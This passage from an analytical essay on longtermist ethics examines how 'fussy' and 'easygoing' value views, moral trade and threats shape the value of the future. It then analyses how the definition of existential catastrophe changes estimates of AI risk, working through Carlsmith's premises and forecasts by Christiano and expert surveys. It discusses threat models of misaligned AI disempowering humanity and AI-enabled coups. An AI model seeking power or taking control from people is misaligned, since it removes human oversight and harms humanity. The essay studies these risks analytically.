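where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718. Suppose U and k are both a million, and humanity can add at most 1. Adding half of that gives 50.00001% of the possible increase in V. For humanity, value is still almost exactly proportional to resources, so the view is just as fussy as before.

An easygoing view therefore has to limit the difference that humanity makes. Let g be the amount of good in humanity's future, with the common-sense utopia as one unit. Then

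V = 1 − e^(−g)

gives the utopia 63% of the maximum, and four times as much good gives 98%.

The future will probably contain some bad things too, and a bounded view can count them in two ways. Let b be the amount of bad, in units that would exactly cancel the same amount of good. Counting good and bad separately gives

V = (1 − e^(−g)) − (1 − e^(−b)),

and counting them jointly gives

V = 1 − e^(−(g − b)) when g is larger than b.

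The table compares the common-sense utopia with a civilisation that fills 10²² stars with good things but leaves one full of bad things.

| View | Common-sense utopia around one star | 10²² stars, with one bad |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on value | About 10⁻²² | Nearly 100%, if people use the stars in the best way |
| Limit on the universe's value | About 10⁻²² | The same |
| Limit on humanity's difference, counted separately | 63% | 37% |
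| Limit on humanity's difference, counted jointly | 63% | Nearly 100% |

Only the last view is easygoing, and it has odd consequences. On this view, a future in which a million galaxies of misery exactly cancel a million galaxies of joy has no value, but adding one happy star system would make it mostly great.

Every view that limits how much value humanity's difference to the universe can have faces another problem. Suppose the rest of the universe is worth either 0 or 10, with equal probability. Humanity could add 1 in either case, making the total 1 or 11. Or it could add 11.1 in the first case and destroy 8.9 in the second, making the total 11.1 or 1.1. The second option is better for the universe, because its higher and lower totals are each 0.1 above the first option's, with the same probabilities. A view that limits the value of humanity's difference may still rank the first option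 higher, because on that view the second option's large gain and large loss almost cancel out.

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that most plausible views are fussy, but they considered only views that can rank every pair of futures and that meet the other standard conditions for measuring value by gambles. Someone who thinks there is no fact about how much better a thousand happy galaxies are than one happy solar system holds neither an easygoing nor a fussy view in their sense. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that such views can be reasonable, and many people who have never studied population ethics may hold one.

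### Uncertainty between moral views

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare two options for someone who thinks three views are equally likely to be right. The cautious option gives a 5% chance of eutopia, a 90% chance of the common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious option gives a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. The table uses the values Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest, with eutopia as the best feasible future and dystopia as the worst.

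| Option | No limits | Limited above and below | Limited above only | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense utopia for certain | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.53 |
| Cautious | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Ambitious | 0.6 | 0.6 | −999.3 | −332.7 |

The cautious option does much better on average because the worst future has a value of −10,000 on the third view. But the average depends on giving the best feasible future a value of 1 on all three views. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. By this method, someone who learned of the discovery should have given the view without limits less than a billionth of its previous weight, which seems absurd.

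Moorhouse and MacAskill prefer two other methods. One rescales the views so that each spreads its values equally widely, and it narrowly favours the cautious option. The other compares the views in pairs, starting from what they have in common, such as how bad suffering is, and it strongly favours the ambitious option. Under both methods, the difference between extinction and the best future matters most on the view without limits, so that fussy view has more influence over choices between futures better than extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill rightly avoid strong conclusions, because a gamble with humanity's future shouldn't depend on which of two rescaling methods is chosen.

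### Would people come to agree?

People can reach a narrow target if they aim for it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aircraft are common because engineers design them to fly. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether people might similarly come to aim for the best future.

For this to happen, most people with power would have to reach an accurate view of what makes the future good and want to act on it, and no earlier event could have already put the best futures out of reach. Even a dictator might then bring about a great future, because he too would learn what was good and want to pursue it. A surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay thought this likely.

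Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that today's moral agreement will extend to the far future. Nearly everyone now values health and wealth, but these help with almost any goal, so people who value them may still have different goals. Moral views that agree about curing diseases might disagree about what to do with a galaxy. In the same way, two people who start at the same spot will still be close together after each walks ten metres, but may be far apart after each walks a hundred miles.

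Superintelligent AI advisers could correct people's mistakes about facts and logic. But people might ask them how to get what they want without ever asking whether they should want it, much as politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook.

The world's billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, though their wealth could earn about $800 billion a year at a 5% return. This gives little reason to expect that great wealth will make people more generous once they have satisfied their own needs. Some selfish desires also have no natural limit. People might want another thousand years of life, more copies of themselves or a galaxy full of shrines to themselves.

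Their main argument against expecting agreement applies whether or not objective moral truths exist. If they do, the truth may seem so strange that people either refuse to act on it or avoid learning it. If they don't, nothing makes people who start with different values end up with exactly the same ones. Two people who both wanted to maximise happiness might still disagree about which experiences were happiest and which kinds of mind could produce them with the fewest resources.

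This is a strong argument against expecting people to agree completely on a fussy view. It matters less if an easygoing view is correct, because people could then disagree about a lot and still produce a mostly great future.

### Moral trade and threats

A minority with the right values might get most of what it wants by trading. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a small group wants to fill the universe with as much happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority the other galaxies, and each would get almost everything it wanted. Some groups could share the same resources. For example, a group that cares only about bliss and another that cares mainly about wisdom might together create minds that are both blissful and wise.

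Trade works well when groups want different things, but badly when two groups both want every galaxy and each considers the other's use of them nearly worthless. If the group with the right values starts with 1% of the resources and has nothing to exchange, the future may be worth about 1% as much as the best achievable one. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that altruists will be about ten times as common among people whose wants keep growing with their resources as in the whole population. That would help but might not be enough.

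Trade also requires ways to enforce agreements, and power spread among enough people that some of them hold the right values. A dictatorship would fail the second condition, and a democracy might too if the majority banned something harmless that a minority considered supremely valuable. Timing also matters, because people who would now be satisfied with a good life on Earth might want galaxies once they were very rich.

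Threats could undo these gains, because a compassionate group is as open to extortion as a compassionate state. Even if nobody carried out a threat, people with good values could lose most of their resources. In the first essay of *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) tentatively estimates that bads such as suffering should have four to ten times the weight of goods such as happiness. At a weight of ten, if 5% of resources went to carrying out threats and 95% to good things, the future would be worth 95% − (10 × 5%) = 45% of the best.

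The table gives the authors' rough expectations if trade otherwise goes well.

| The right moral view | If nobody carries out threats | If people carry out some threats |
|---|---|---|
| Low limit, good and bad counted jointly | A mostly great future is likely | Still likely, unless bads weigh far more than goods |
| Low limit, good and bad counted separately | Likely | Unlikely |
| No limit | Unlikely, unless other groups' aims are compatible | Less likely still |

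Self-interest alone would probably not lead to a mostly great future. It has made the world much richer, because both sides of an ordinary trade benefit. But selfish people have little reason to create happy strangers in distant galaxies, and they might create unhappy digital servants.

MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. He later raised this to between 5% and 10% because of the possibilities of agreement and trade. He has no model that produces these figures, so they are best treated as his considered judgement.

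### Is a common-sense utopia enough?

Many people will feel that a happy, free and recognisably human world is good enough, whatever score a value function gives it. In his answers to readers, Moorhouse described a similar position, which he called the "humanity forever" view. On this view, great futures continue our own values, and a civilisation of strange successors might contain nothing we care about. He thinks his and MacAskill's arguments weaken this position but don't refute it.

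He also warned against assuming that a future is barren because it is worth only a tiny fraction of the best possible one. Our world with all its pain removed might be worth that little, but its joys and discoveries would be no less real. This is right, and it makes the conclusion much easier to accept. On a fussy view, the common-sense utopia scores low because the best futures are enormous, even though its inhabitants have everything they want.

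MacAskill has since proposed a different way to measure value in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026). Under the total view, the best use of resources would probably be to find the happy mind that is most efficient to run and copy it endlessly. He finds such a future impoverished. He compares the possible kinds of experience to a colour wheel, where each good experience lights up one point. The first few experiences of a kind make that part of the wheel much brighter, but further copies add less and less. On this view, the best future would light up as much of the wheel as possible.

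This avoids a universe of identical copies, but it probably doesn't make the target easy to reach. By default, each experience lights only a tiny area, so even a hundred billion varied people might leave most of the wheel dark. The view also has trouble with very bad worlds. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents*, a critique of the essay, points out that if suffering saturates in the same way, a billion tortured lives could count the same as a trillion. If it doesn't, tiny chances of immense suffering dominate every decision, which brings back the extreme gambles that MacAskill wanted to avoid.

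The Cosmos Institute also objects to the whole method. Drawing on John Stuart Mill, it argues that people discover what is worth wanting by living in different ways and arguing about the results. A theorist cannot work this out in advance, because the people whose experience would test the theory have not yet lived. This objection counts against building a future from a formula, but it has less force against MacAskill's practical advice, since he thinks people should assume they have almost no idea what the best future looks like. He recommends aiming for "viatopia", a state in which existential risk is low, many moral views can flourish and people make major decisions after careful thought. That is close to the open society the institute wants, and both sides agree that some futures are much better than others.

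### A catastrophe without victims

The word "catastrophe" suggests that something terrible has happened to somebody. But in a common-sense utopia everyone is happy, and the people who would have lived in other galaxies never exist. If an outcome can be bad only by being bad for some particular person, then this outcome involves no loss.

But that principle has implausible implications. A plan to limit climate change would affect who meets whom and so, after a few generations, who exists. If we rejected the plan, people living later on a ruined planet couldn't say they would have been better off with it, because they would never have existed. Yet most of us think that leaving people a ruined planet is worse. So a future can be worse without being worse for anyone in particular. It doesn't follow that failing to create more happy people is a loss of the same kind as a ruined planet, and many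 philosophers deny that it is.

*Supplement* (MacAskill 2026), a technical companion to the series, defines an existential catastrophe as something this century that essentially guarantees a future within 0.1 percentage points of zero value. On a view that sets no limit on value, a treaty that permanently confined humanity to the solar system would meet this definition, as extinction would, even if humanity thrived there. It would reduce the value of humanity's future to far less than 0.1% of the best. On an easygoing view, the treaty might lose almost none of the achievable value.

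So the name depends on a disputed theory of value, even when everyone agrees about what life in that future would be like. Bostrom's term "flawed realization" has the same problem, since someone has to judge how serious the flaw is. "Shortfall" is clearer for a future that nobody regrets, and "catastrophe" is best kept for cases where some event closed off much better futures.

### Survival or quality?

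Whatever its name, a large shortfall could matter as much as the risk of extinction. MacAskill writes the expected value of the future as

S × F,

where S is the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe this century and F is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one. Suppose S is 80% and F is 10%, which is close to what he believes. Removing all the risk would raise the expected value from 8% to 10%. Making every surviving future the best feasible one would raise it to 80%. The second gain is 36 times the first. Raising F from 10% to just 12.5% would do as much good as removing the risk entirely.

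In the discussion of *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, one participant objected that people who study AI alignment closely tend to put the chance of disaster far above 10%. That weakens the argument, but even if S were only 20%, solving the problem of quality would still be worth 2.25 times as much as solving survival. Survival becomes the larger problem only when S is lower than F. For someone with an easygoing view who puts F at 90%, that would be true even with an 80% chance of survival.

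MacAskill adds that a world in which someone prevents a catastrophe was probably badly run. For example, imagine that the world is equally likely to be well run, with an F of 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with an F of 1% and a 38% risk. If your work prevented a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that you live in the badly run world, so the expected F falls from 10% to 1.9%. A participant in the discussion replied that competition between companies and countries could make a world both dangerous and flourishing, so the worlds that people barely save might be unusually good ones.

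Bentham's Bulldog, a blogger who works for Forethought, argues in *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better* (2026) that work on improving futures in which humanity survives is badly neglected. The blogger thinks that only about ten people are specifically trying to bring about a near-best long-term future. In a simple model, the risk of extinction is 10%. If humanity survives, the chance of a near-best future is 10%, and any other future is worth 1% as much. By those numbers, eliminating extinction risk would be worth about as much as raising the chance of a near-best future by 1.2 percentage points, though Bentham's Bulldog gives the figure as 1.9.

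Most people don't want to die, so they have a reason to support efforts to prevent human extinction. MacAskill calculates that Americans should be willing to pay more than $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that would kill them all. But few voters would pay anything to ensure that settlers use a distant galaxy well. Work on improving a future in which humanity survives is therefore neglected, but it may also be harder, because its supporters have to persuade people to care about something new.

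MacAskill considers tractability the weakest part of his case. A single government can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic, but rules for dividing up outer space or protecting digital minds need wide agreement. Some of these questions will arise only after AI has become much more capable. By then, today's research may be out of date, and AI systems could do the research better. If superintelligence arrives within three years, a new field of research may be too late to help.

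People may also be unable to predict which actions will help. Bentham's Bulldog argues that our position differs from that of cave dwellers trying to improve the distant future because we may soon make decisions that last, a possibility MacAskill defended in *Persistent Path-Dependence*. But lasting decisions can still have effects that nobody foresees. For example, giving digital minds the vote might protect them from abuse or leave humans permanently outvoted. Preventing extinction is a clearer aim, although another participant in the discussion pointed out that survival is bad if it leads to a future full of suffering.

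Because of these doubts, MacAskill claims only that the two kinds of work have roughly similar priority. He notes that work on AI takeover also looked hopeless a decade ago. Some projects serve both aims. For example, preventing an AI-enabled coup would reduce the risk of a permanent dictatorship and keep more moral views in a position to bargain. Moorhouse was asked whether it would be wiser to improve the likely future than to aim for one we will probably miss. He said he hoped the two approaches would recommend much the same things, such as limiting concentrations of power.

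## What a chain of premises measures under each definition

The total probability of an existential catastrophe is the sum of two terms, and Carlsmith's six premises cover only the first:

P(C) = P(D) × P(C given D) + P(not D) × P(C given not D).

Here D is disempowerment by misaligned AI before 2070, and C is an existential catastrophe from any cause by that date. Carlsmith's credences make the first term about 5.1%. The second term is the 94.6% chance that this disempowerment does not happen, multiplied by the chance of catastrophe in that case. The total is about 10% if that second chance is 5%, and about 52% if it is 50%. Two people who accept all six of his numbers can therefore still differ by a factor of five on the total risk.

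Someone who reserves the term for outcomes nearly as bad as extinction might reasonably choose 5%, while someone with a fussy moral view who counts the loss of most achievable value might reasonably choose 50% or more. The gap is easy to miss when the argument is stated in the negative. In an appendix, Carlsmith restates his premises as claims that each step will not happen, and gets a 95% probability of avoiding "scenarios like the one discussed in the report". A hasty reader could mistake this for a 95% chance that the future goes well.

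Even people who define existential risk broadly can leave out the second term. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, follow Ord, so their definition includes futures in which humans survive but are stuck in a much worse state. They then ask four questions, each with a probability: whether transformative AI arrives (p₁), whether it takes over the most important decisions (p₂), whether its goals are misaligned (p₃), and, if they are aligned at first, whether it fails to correct them when they later prove wrong (p₄). Two paths lead to doom, and their combined probability is

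p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄.

In one of Growiec and Prettner's illustrative scenarios, the AI is certain to arrive, and the probabilities are 30% for takeover, 30% for misalignment and 50% for failure to correct. The two paths then have probabilities of 9% and 10.5%, or about 20% together. In the 70% of futures where AI never takes over, they set the existential risk from AI to zero. A 10% chance of a permanent dictatorship in those futures would add seven percentage points to the total. They acknowledge that the total risk is greater than their analysis shows, because they leave out accidents and deliberate misuse.

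### How much of the second term is due to AI?

"Not D" covers every future without that disaster, including futures in which nobody builds advanced AI. Carlsmith's credences imply a 35% chance that the systems he describes will not be possible and affordable by 2070, and a 59.6% chance that they will be but will not disempower humanity. A nuclear war could ruin the future in either case, so the second term includes risks that do not come from AI.

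Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 6% in worlds where such AI is possible and 3% in worlds where it is not. The second term is then

59.6% × 6% + 35% × 3% = 4.6%.

If the worlds with AI would have had a 3% risk without it, AI adds only 1.8 percentage points.

But the 3% may be the wrong comparison. A world might lack advanced AI in 2070 because a war destroyed its chip factories, and a world that has just fought such a war is in more danger for other reasons. Greaves distinguishes between conditioning and imaging. Conditioning on the absence of AI means considering all the worlds that lack it, including those wrecked by war. Imaging means taking the worlds that have AI and estimating how they would have gone without it, which is the comparison needed to blame AI for a catastrophe.

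AI could also prevent catastrophes, for example by speeding up vaccine development. If the worlds with AI have a 6% risk but would have had an 8% risk without it, AI reduces the second term by 1.2 percentage points. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne mention this possibility in a footnote to *AI Survival Stories*. To isolate the risk from AI, they suggest subtracting the probability that something else destroys humanity from the probability that anything does.

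Subtraction works best when each disaster has one cause. Cappelen and his co-authors discuss a terrorist organisation that is already very powerful and needs only a little help from AI to threaten everyone. They allow that one could attribute this disaster to something other than AI. A dictator poses a similar problem. If he would have seized power even without AI, AI did not cause the coup. But if his regime would have collapsed after twelve years and AI made it permanent, AI caused the existential catastrophe, because most of the future's value would otherwise have been preserved.

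### One forecast, several probabilities

The example below holds one imaginary person's expectations fixed, to separate disagreements about definitions from disagreements about the facts. The figures are invented, and extinction is worth 0.

| Future | Probability | Value | Contribution to expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-best | 10% | 100 | 10 |
| Pleasant but wasteful | 60% | 5 | 3 |
| Permanent human dictatorship | 10% | 0.5 | 0.05 |
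| AI takeover | 15% | 0 | 0 |
| Vast suffering under human rule | 5% | −100 | −5 |

The expected value is 8.05. If only disempowerment by AI counts as an existential catastrophe, the probability of one is 15%. If any future that loses at least 90% of the expected value counts, the cut-off is 0.805, the dictatorship and the suffering also count, and the probability is 30%. If any future that loses at least 90% of the best achievable value counts, the cut-off is 10, the wasteful future also counts, and the probability is 90%.

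Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), the technical supplement to the *Better Futures* series, counts a future as an existential catastrophe only if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. Only the takeover falls in that range, so the probability is again 15%, but for a different reason. The dictatorship's value is slightly above the range, and the suffering's value, at −100, is far below it. The suffering therefore counts as a future in which humanity "survived", which lowers the average value of surviving futures to 8.05 ÷ 0.85, or about 9.5.

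A Forethought essay discusses a similar oddity involving aliens. If a misaligned AI fills space with worthless structures, and aliens would otherwise have used that space well, life from Earth has made the universe much worse. The value of that outcome is far below zero, so on a literal reading of the definition the takeover is not an existential catastrophe. The essay avoids this by setting zero at the value of a takeover by AI systems that feel nothing and have worthless goals. A pandemic that killed every human but spared other species might not count as an existential catastrophe either, because according to the essay, another species would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually.

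The definition can even determine whether AI appears to make things better or worse. Suppose that without advanced AI our imaginary forecaster would give an 8% chance to a near-best future, 80% to a wasteful one, 2% to a dictatorship, 9% to extinction from some other cause, and 1% to vast suffering. If losing 90% of the best value counts as a catastrophe, the risk is 92% without AI and 90% with it, so AI seems to make the world slightly safer. If losing 90% of the expected value counts as a catastrophe, the risk is 12% without AI and 30% with it. The expected value is 11.01 without AI and 8.05 with it, so anyone who decided to build AI because of the first comparison would be making a mistake.

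### When small changes in value matter

A threshold can also turn a small change of opinion into a large change in the reported risk. With Greaves's lower threshold of 50%, the cut-off is half of 8.05, or about 4.03. The wasteful future is worth 5, so it does not count as a catastrophe, and the probability of catastrophe stays at 30%. If the forecaster instead values the wasteful future at 3, the expected value falls to 6.85 and the cut-off to about 3.43. The wasteful future is then below the cut-off, and the probability of catastrophe rises from 30% to 90%.

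The switch happens when a pleasant civilisation is worth about 3.6% of the best one. Hardly anyone could say with confidence whether the figure is 3.5% or 3.7%, but the estimated risk is three times as high at 3.5% as at 3.7%, even though the forecaster's beliefs about AI, dictators and everything else in the world are the same.

At the 90% threshold, the wasteful future is well above the cut-off, but a forecaster who becomes more pessimistic can report a lower risk. If the suffering were worth −200 instead of −100, the expected value would fall to 3.05 and the cut-off to 0.305. The dictatorship, at 0.5, would no longer count as a catastrophe, so the probability of catastrophe would fall from 30% to 20%.

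The choice between definitions based on value matters much less if most futures are either excellent or nearly worthless. If the wasteful future were worth 95, the expected value would be 62.05, and every cut-off used here would give 30%. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers one possible reason to expect such a divide, which is that any society that survives will very likely come to take a near-best form. Moorhouse and MacAskill give good reasons to doubt this.

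A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum summary of that paper, prefers the weaker claim that most possible lock-ins that move us away from the best outcomes would leave the world less than 10% as good as it would have been. If so, most harmful lock-ins would be existential catastrophes even at the higher threshold. But the claim doesn't apply to people who waste their prospects without locking anything in, which is the case where the definitions disagree most.

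### Pessimism about people and the last premise

Carlsmith's last premise depends on comparing a future under AI with one under humans. He points out that human disempowerment is less bad if the AI systems would create a good future. They might, for example, be conscious and enjoy their existence, or share some of our values because their training partly worked. He is more skeptical that all intelligent systems eventually discover what is right and pursue it. A program designed to lose at chess doesn't start trying to win as it becomes more intelligent. Greaves adds that even AI systems with no feelings might avert a catastrophe after replacing humanity if they created large numbers of other beings with good lives.

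Pessimism about people weakens the premise in the same way as optimism about AI. Suppose the AI systems in the example have tolerable values, and the future they create is worth 2 instead of 0. The expected value before the takeover is then 8.35, and the takeover removes 6.35 of it, or 76%, which is not an existential catastrophe at the 90% threshold. Someone who assumed the same about the AI but thought futures without a takeover were worth 50 on average would calculate an expected value of 42.8 and a loss of 95%, which is above the threshold.

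If the AI systems' future were worth 5, as much as the pleasant but wasteful human one, the loss would be 43%, below even the lower threshold. So anyone persuaded by Moorhouse and MacAskill that people will probably waste most of their prospects has a reason to lower Carlsmith's 95%. This would change his total only modestly, since lowering the last premise's probability to 70% reduces the first term from 5.1% to 3.8%.

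None of this applies if the benchmark is the best achievable future. A future worth 2 has lost 98% of the best value, however badly people would have behaved, so pessimism about people doesn't affect the last premise. It does raise the second term, because more futures under human rule fall short of the best. Critics and defenders of Carlsmith therefore need to use the same benchmark for both terms. It would be unfair to compare an AI takeover with the best that people could achieve, and a human dictatorship with the average of what they will probably do.

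It also matters which humans the AI systems would displace. If a takeover worth 2 happened only where a dictator would otherwise have won, it would raise the value of the future from 0.5 to 2. Forethought's essay on human takeover lends some support to this kind of case by arguing that people who seize power may be worse than AI systems that do. But in the LessWrong discussion of that essay, a former staff member of the Center on Long-Term Risk recalled that colleagues had often discussed the comparison, and that the commenter and several others had concluded that human takeover was probably better on average.

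### Parallel branches

The most direct way to repair the argument is to give each kind of outcome its own chain of premises. One chain would cover AI takeover, another would cover a small group using obedient AI to seize and keep power, and a third would cover people creating digital minds that suffer. Adding the results gives a total, provided that no future is counted twice.

Double counting is easy because a dictator can also cause vast suffering. Suppose one research team puts the chance of a permanent human dictatorship at 13%, another puts the chance of vast suffering under human rule at 5%, and 3 percentage points of each estimate are the same futures. The chance of at least one of these outcomes is

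13% + 5% − 3% = 15%,

rather than 18%. Similarly, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* separates extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment, but notes that these may overlap.

One bad outcome can also follow another. A dictator might take power in 2050 and lose it to his own AI systems in 2060. The chain for dictatorship and the chain for AI takeover would both include this future, and both events might be existential catastrophes, since each could remove most of the value that remained. An estimate of total risk should count this future only once. Sorting futures by how they end would put this one under AI takeover, although the dictator had already done most of the damage.

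The branches also affect each other. *Misalignment or misuse?* describes a dilemma in which aligned AI makes a takeover by AI less likely but a takeover by people easier. The table gives invented probabilities that match the 15% and 10% in the five-future example.

| | AI takeover | Permanent human dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| If alignment succeeds | 5% | 15% |
| If alignment fails | 30% | 2.5% |
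| Overall, if success has a 60% chance | 15% | 10% |
| Overall, if success has a 90% chance | 7.5% | 13.75% |

Suppose a research programme raises the chance of success from 60% to 90%. In a chain that covers only takeover, the risk falls by 7.5 percentage points. The combined risk falls by only 3.75 points, from 25% to 21.25%, because dictatorship becomes more likely. Alignment research is still worth doing in this example, but it reduces the combined risk by half as much as the takeover estimate alone would suggest. Someone choosing between programmes needs the probability of each outcome given each choice. Cappelen and colleagues likewise suggest that the probability of doom conditional on a safety strategy may be more useful than a single overall figure.

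### Several reported probabilities

Forecasters could instead publish a separate probability for each outcome and let readers add up the ones that matter to them. In the five-future example, they would report 15% for AI takeover, 10% for human dictatorship, 5% for vast suffering and 60% for a pleasant but wasteful future. A reader who cares only about AI takeover would use the 15%, while one who also counts dictatorship and vast suffering would get 30%. Both could use the same forecast without first agreeing on what counts as an existential catastrophe.

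The probabilities can be added together only if each future belongs to exactly one category, so the list needs a clear place for a cruel dictatorship. The categories should also describe what happens as plainly as possible. People may disagree about what counts as "a wasteful future", but people with different values could all estimate the chance that a treaty permanently confines humanity to the solar system.

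A list of probabilities does not show how much each outcome matters. Vast suffering has the smallest probability in the example, but reduces the expected value more than any other outcome. Readers who want to compare the outcomes still have to supply their own values. Journalists would also probably quote only one number, and the most dramatic is the 90% chance of missing a near-best future.

### Expected shortfall

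A third repair does away with the threshold and measures how far the future falls short of the best on average. Each future contributes

probability × (100 − value).

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) takes a similar approach to choosing problems. It uses "grand challenge" for any development that significantly affects the expected value of the future, even if the effect is far from drastic. For example, a technology that might let a totalitarian regime permanently seize 1% of all resources would qualify.

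In the five-future example, the total shortfall is 100 − 8.05 = 91.95, which the table divides among the futures. The last column shows how much ruling out each future would raise the expected value if the remaining futures kept their relative probabilities.

| Future | Expected shortfall | Gain from ruling it out |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant but wasteful | 57 | 4.6 |
| AI takeover | 15 | 1.4 |
| Vast suffering under human rule | 10 | 5.7 |
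| Permanent human dictatorship | 9.95 | 0.8 |

This measure has no sudden jumps. If the forecaster lowers the value of the wasteful future from 5 to 3, the total shortfall rises only from 91.95 to 93.15, whereas the probability of catastrophe tripled at the 50% threshold.

But the shortfall column is a poor guide to what people should work on, because it measures the gain from turning each bad future into the best one. Ruling out a takeover would usually lead to the wasteful future instead, and sometimes to a dictatorship or vast suffering, so it is worth 1.4 in the example, not 15. Ruling out vast suffering is worth the most, although it ranks only third by shortfall, because almost any future that replaced it would be enormously better.

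Expected shortfall also depends heavily on moral views. Someone with an easygoing view might value the wasteful future at 80, which would reduce its shortfall to 12 and make AI takeover the largest part of the total. Someone who valued vast suffering at −1,000 would give it a shortfall of 55, almost as much as the wasteful future has in the table. A published figure would therefore mean very little without the values used to calculate it.

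Forethought's own calculations vary even more widely, though only two numbers change, the chance that humanity survives this century and the average value of the future if it does. Across the combinations Forethought considers reasonable, improving the quality of surviving futures is between 1.9 and 9,801 times as large a problem as ensuring survival. Forethought settles on a factor of about 100.

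### In defence of the narrow premise

The difficulties with these repairs make Carlsmith's narrow argument look better, partly because its outcome is clearer. In 2070, people could see whether AI systems had taken power from nearly everyone, even if they could not yet be sure the loss was permanent, but they would have no way to see whether humanity had lost 90% of the value it might have achieved. Carlsmith admits that several of his premises are imprecise, but he thinks the overall probability of permanent disempowerment by 2070 is less ambiguous.

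The first five premises also require very little moral theory. Someone who wants as many happy lives as possible and someone who cares only about people alive today can agree that the chance of an AI takeover is 15%. Their values matter for the last premise, but even there most people with either view will agree that losing control to a hostile AI would be terrible. They would probably disagree about whether a happy civilisation confined to one solar system is a catastrophe.

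Finally, the narrow argument concerns one cause, so it can guide the people trying to remove that cause. If engineers made AI takeover impossible in the five-future example, the risk measured by the narrow argument would fall from 15% to zero, while the probability of losing 90% of the best value would fall only from 90% to about 88%. The second change correctly shows how little their success would do to bring about a near-best future, but it would be a poor way to judge their work. Greaves allows for this kind of specialisation when she suggests that a definition could require a catastrophe to have a particular source, such as a badly managed new technology.

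These are good reasons to keep the chain as it is, as long as people who quote the result say that it covers only misaligned power-seeking. But deciding how to divide money between alignment and protection against coups also requires estimates for other outcomes, because success at alignment can make protection against coups more urgent. Separate probabilities for those outcomes would be better than a wider premise, because they would leave Carlsmith's estimate intact and let readers apply their own values.

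### Survival as the dividing line

Cappelen and his co-authors divide the outcomes differently. Their argument has only two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Their paper describes four ways humanity could survive. Scientific barriers could stop AI from becoming powerful enough, humanity could ban the research, the AI systems' goals could keep them from destroying humanity, or people could reliably detect and disable dangerous systems.

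Humanity is destroyed if all four safeguards fail. The chance of this is the product of four estimates, each giving the chance that one safeguard fails if the earlier ones have already failed. If each safeguard has a 50% chance of working, the chance of destruction is 6.25%. It falls to 0.01% if each has a 90% chance of working, and rises to about 66% if each has a 10% chance. The safeguards do not have to be independent, because each estimate takes the earlier failures into account.

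"Destruction" here includes extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy in which AI systems leave people unable to make meaningful choices. It does not include a loss of control in which AI systems govern humanity but allow people considerable freedom in their private lives. Carlsmith would count that as disempowerment if it were permanent and nobody had intended it. Cappelen and his co-authors therefore consider fewer outcomes than Carlsmith does, but they consider more causes, because they include terrorists who use powerful AI to destroy humanity and he does not.

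Suppose that the 15% chance of AI takeover in the five-future example consists of a 9% chance of destruction, as the paper defines it, and a 6% chance of mild rule by AI. Under that definition, the risk is 9% and humanity's chance of survival is 91%. That 91% includes the permanent human dictatorship, because the definition covers only loss of autonomy to AI systems. It also includes vast suffering, if the victims are animals or digital minds and the humans responsible are doing well.

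## What forecasts and surveys say about these outcomes

In April 2023, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano estimated a 22% chance of an AI takeover and a 46% chance that humanity would have irreversibly "messed up our future" within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. The difference of 24 percentage points comes from futures that go wrong without an AI takeover.

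Christiano put 9 of those percentage points on most people dying for some other reason, such as a more destructive war or terrorism. The other 15 cover failures such as a permanent dystopia, unwise commitments, or humanity driving itself crazy. They include a permanent dictatorship run by people, but Christiano did not say how likely he thought that was. One reader asked him for a breakdown, on the grounds that life under a regime like the one Orwell described is very different from life in a world designed for torture.

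These were rough guesses. Christiano said readers should treat them as having half a significant figure, and that he might say 33% one day and 66% another. The only one that had much to do with his job was the 15% chance that AI systems built by humans take over, which is part of the 22%.

Another participant in the discussion gave takeover a probability of 24%, other catastrophes only about 7%, and outcomes that fit no category a third. This participant thought the world was so robust that ruining it would take active effort. Christiano agreed that it is fairly robust against extinction, since a threat such as a deadly pandemic forces people to respond. He saw no similar feedback to protect it from other failures, because a society that has committed itself to a bad principle may never notice that anything is wrong.

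The remaining 54% includes futures that, as another reader noted, are neither good nor irreversibly ruined. Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of utopia and a 90% chance of a thousand-year tyranny, after which it faces the same odds again. On average it would go through nine tyrannies, or 9,000 years of misery, but it would almost certainly reach utopia in the end. Those years would be terrible for everyone living in them, but they would make up less than a thousandth of one percent of a billion-year future. A dictatorship therefore belongs in Christiano's 46% only if it would never end. The reader noted that under one immortal ruler, this depends on a single person's psychology.

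### Recent forecasts of power grabs

Surveys from 2025 and 2026 come closer to covering people who use AI to gain power. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries about 24 risks between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

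On average, the experts gave "power centralization" an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies took no new measures against AI risks. The chance fell to 11% with pragmatic, cost-effective measures. Their estimates for misalignment were similar, at about 17% and 9%.

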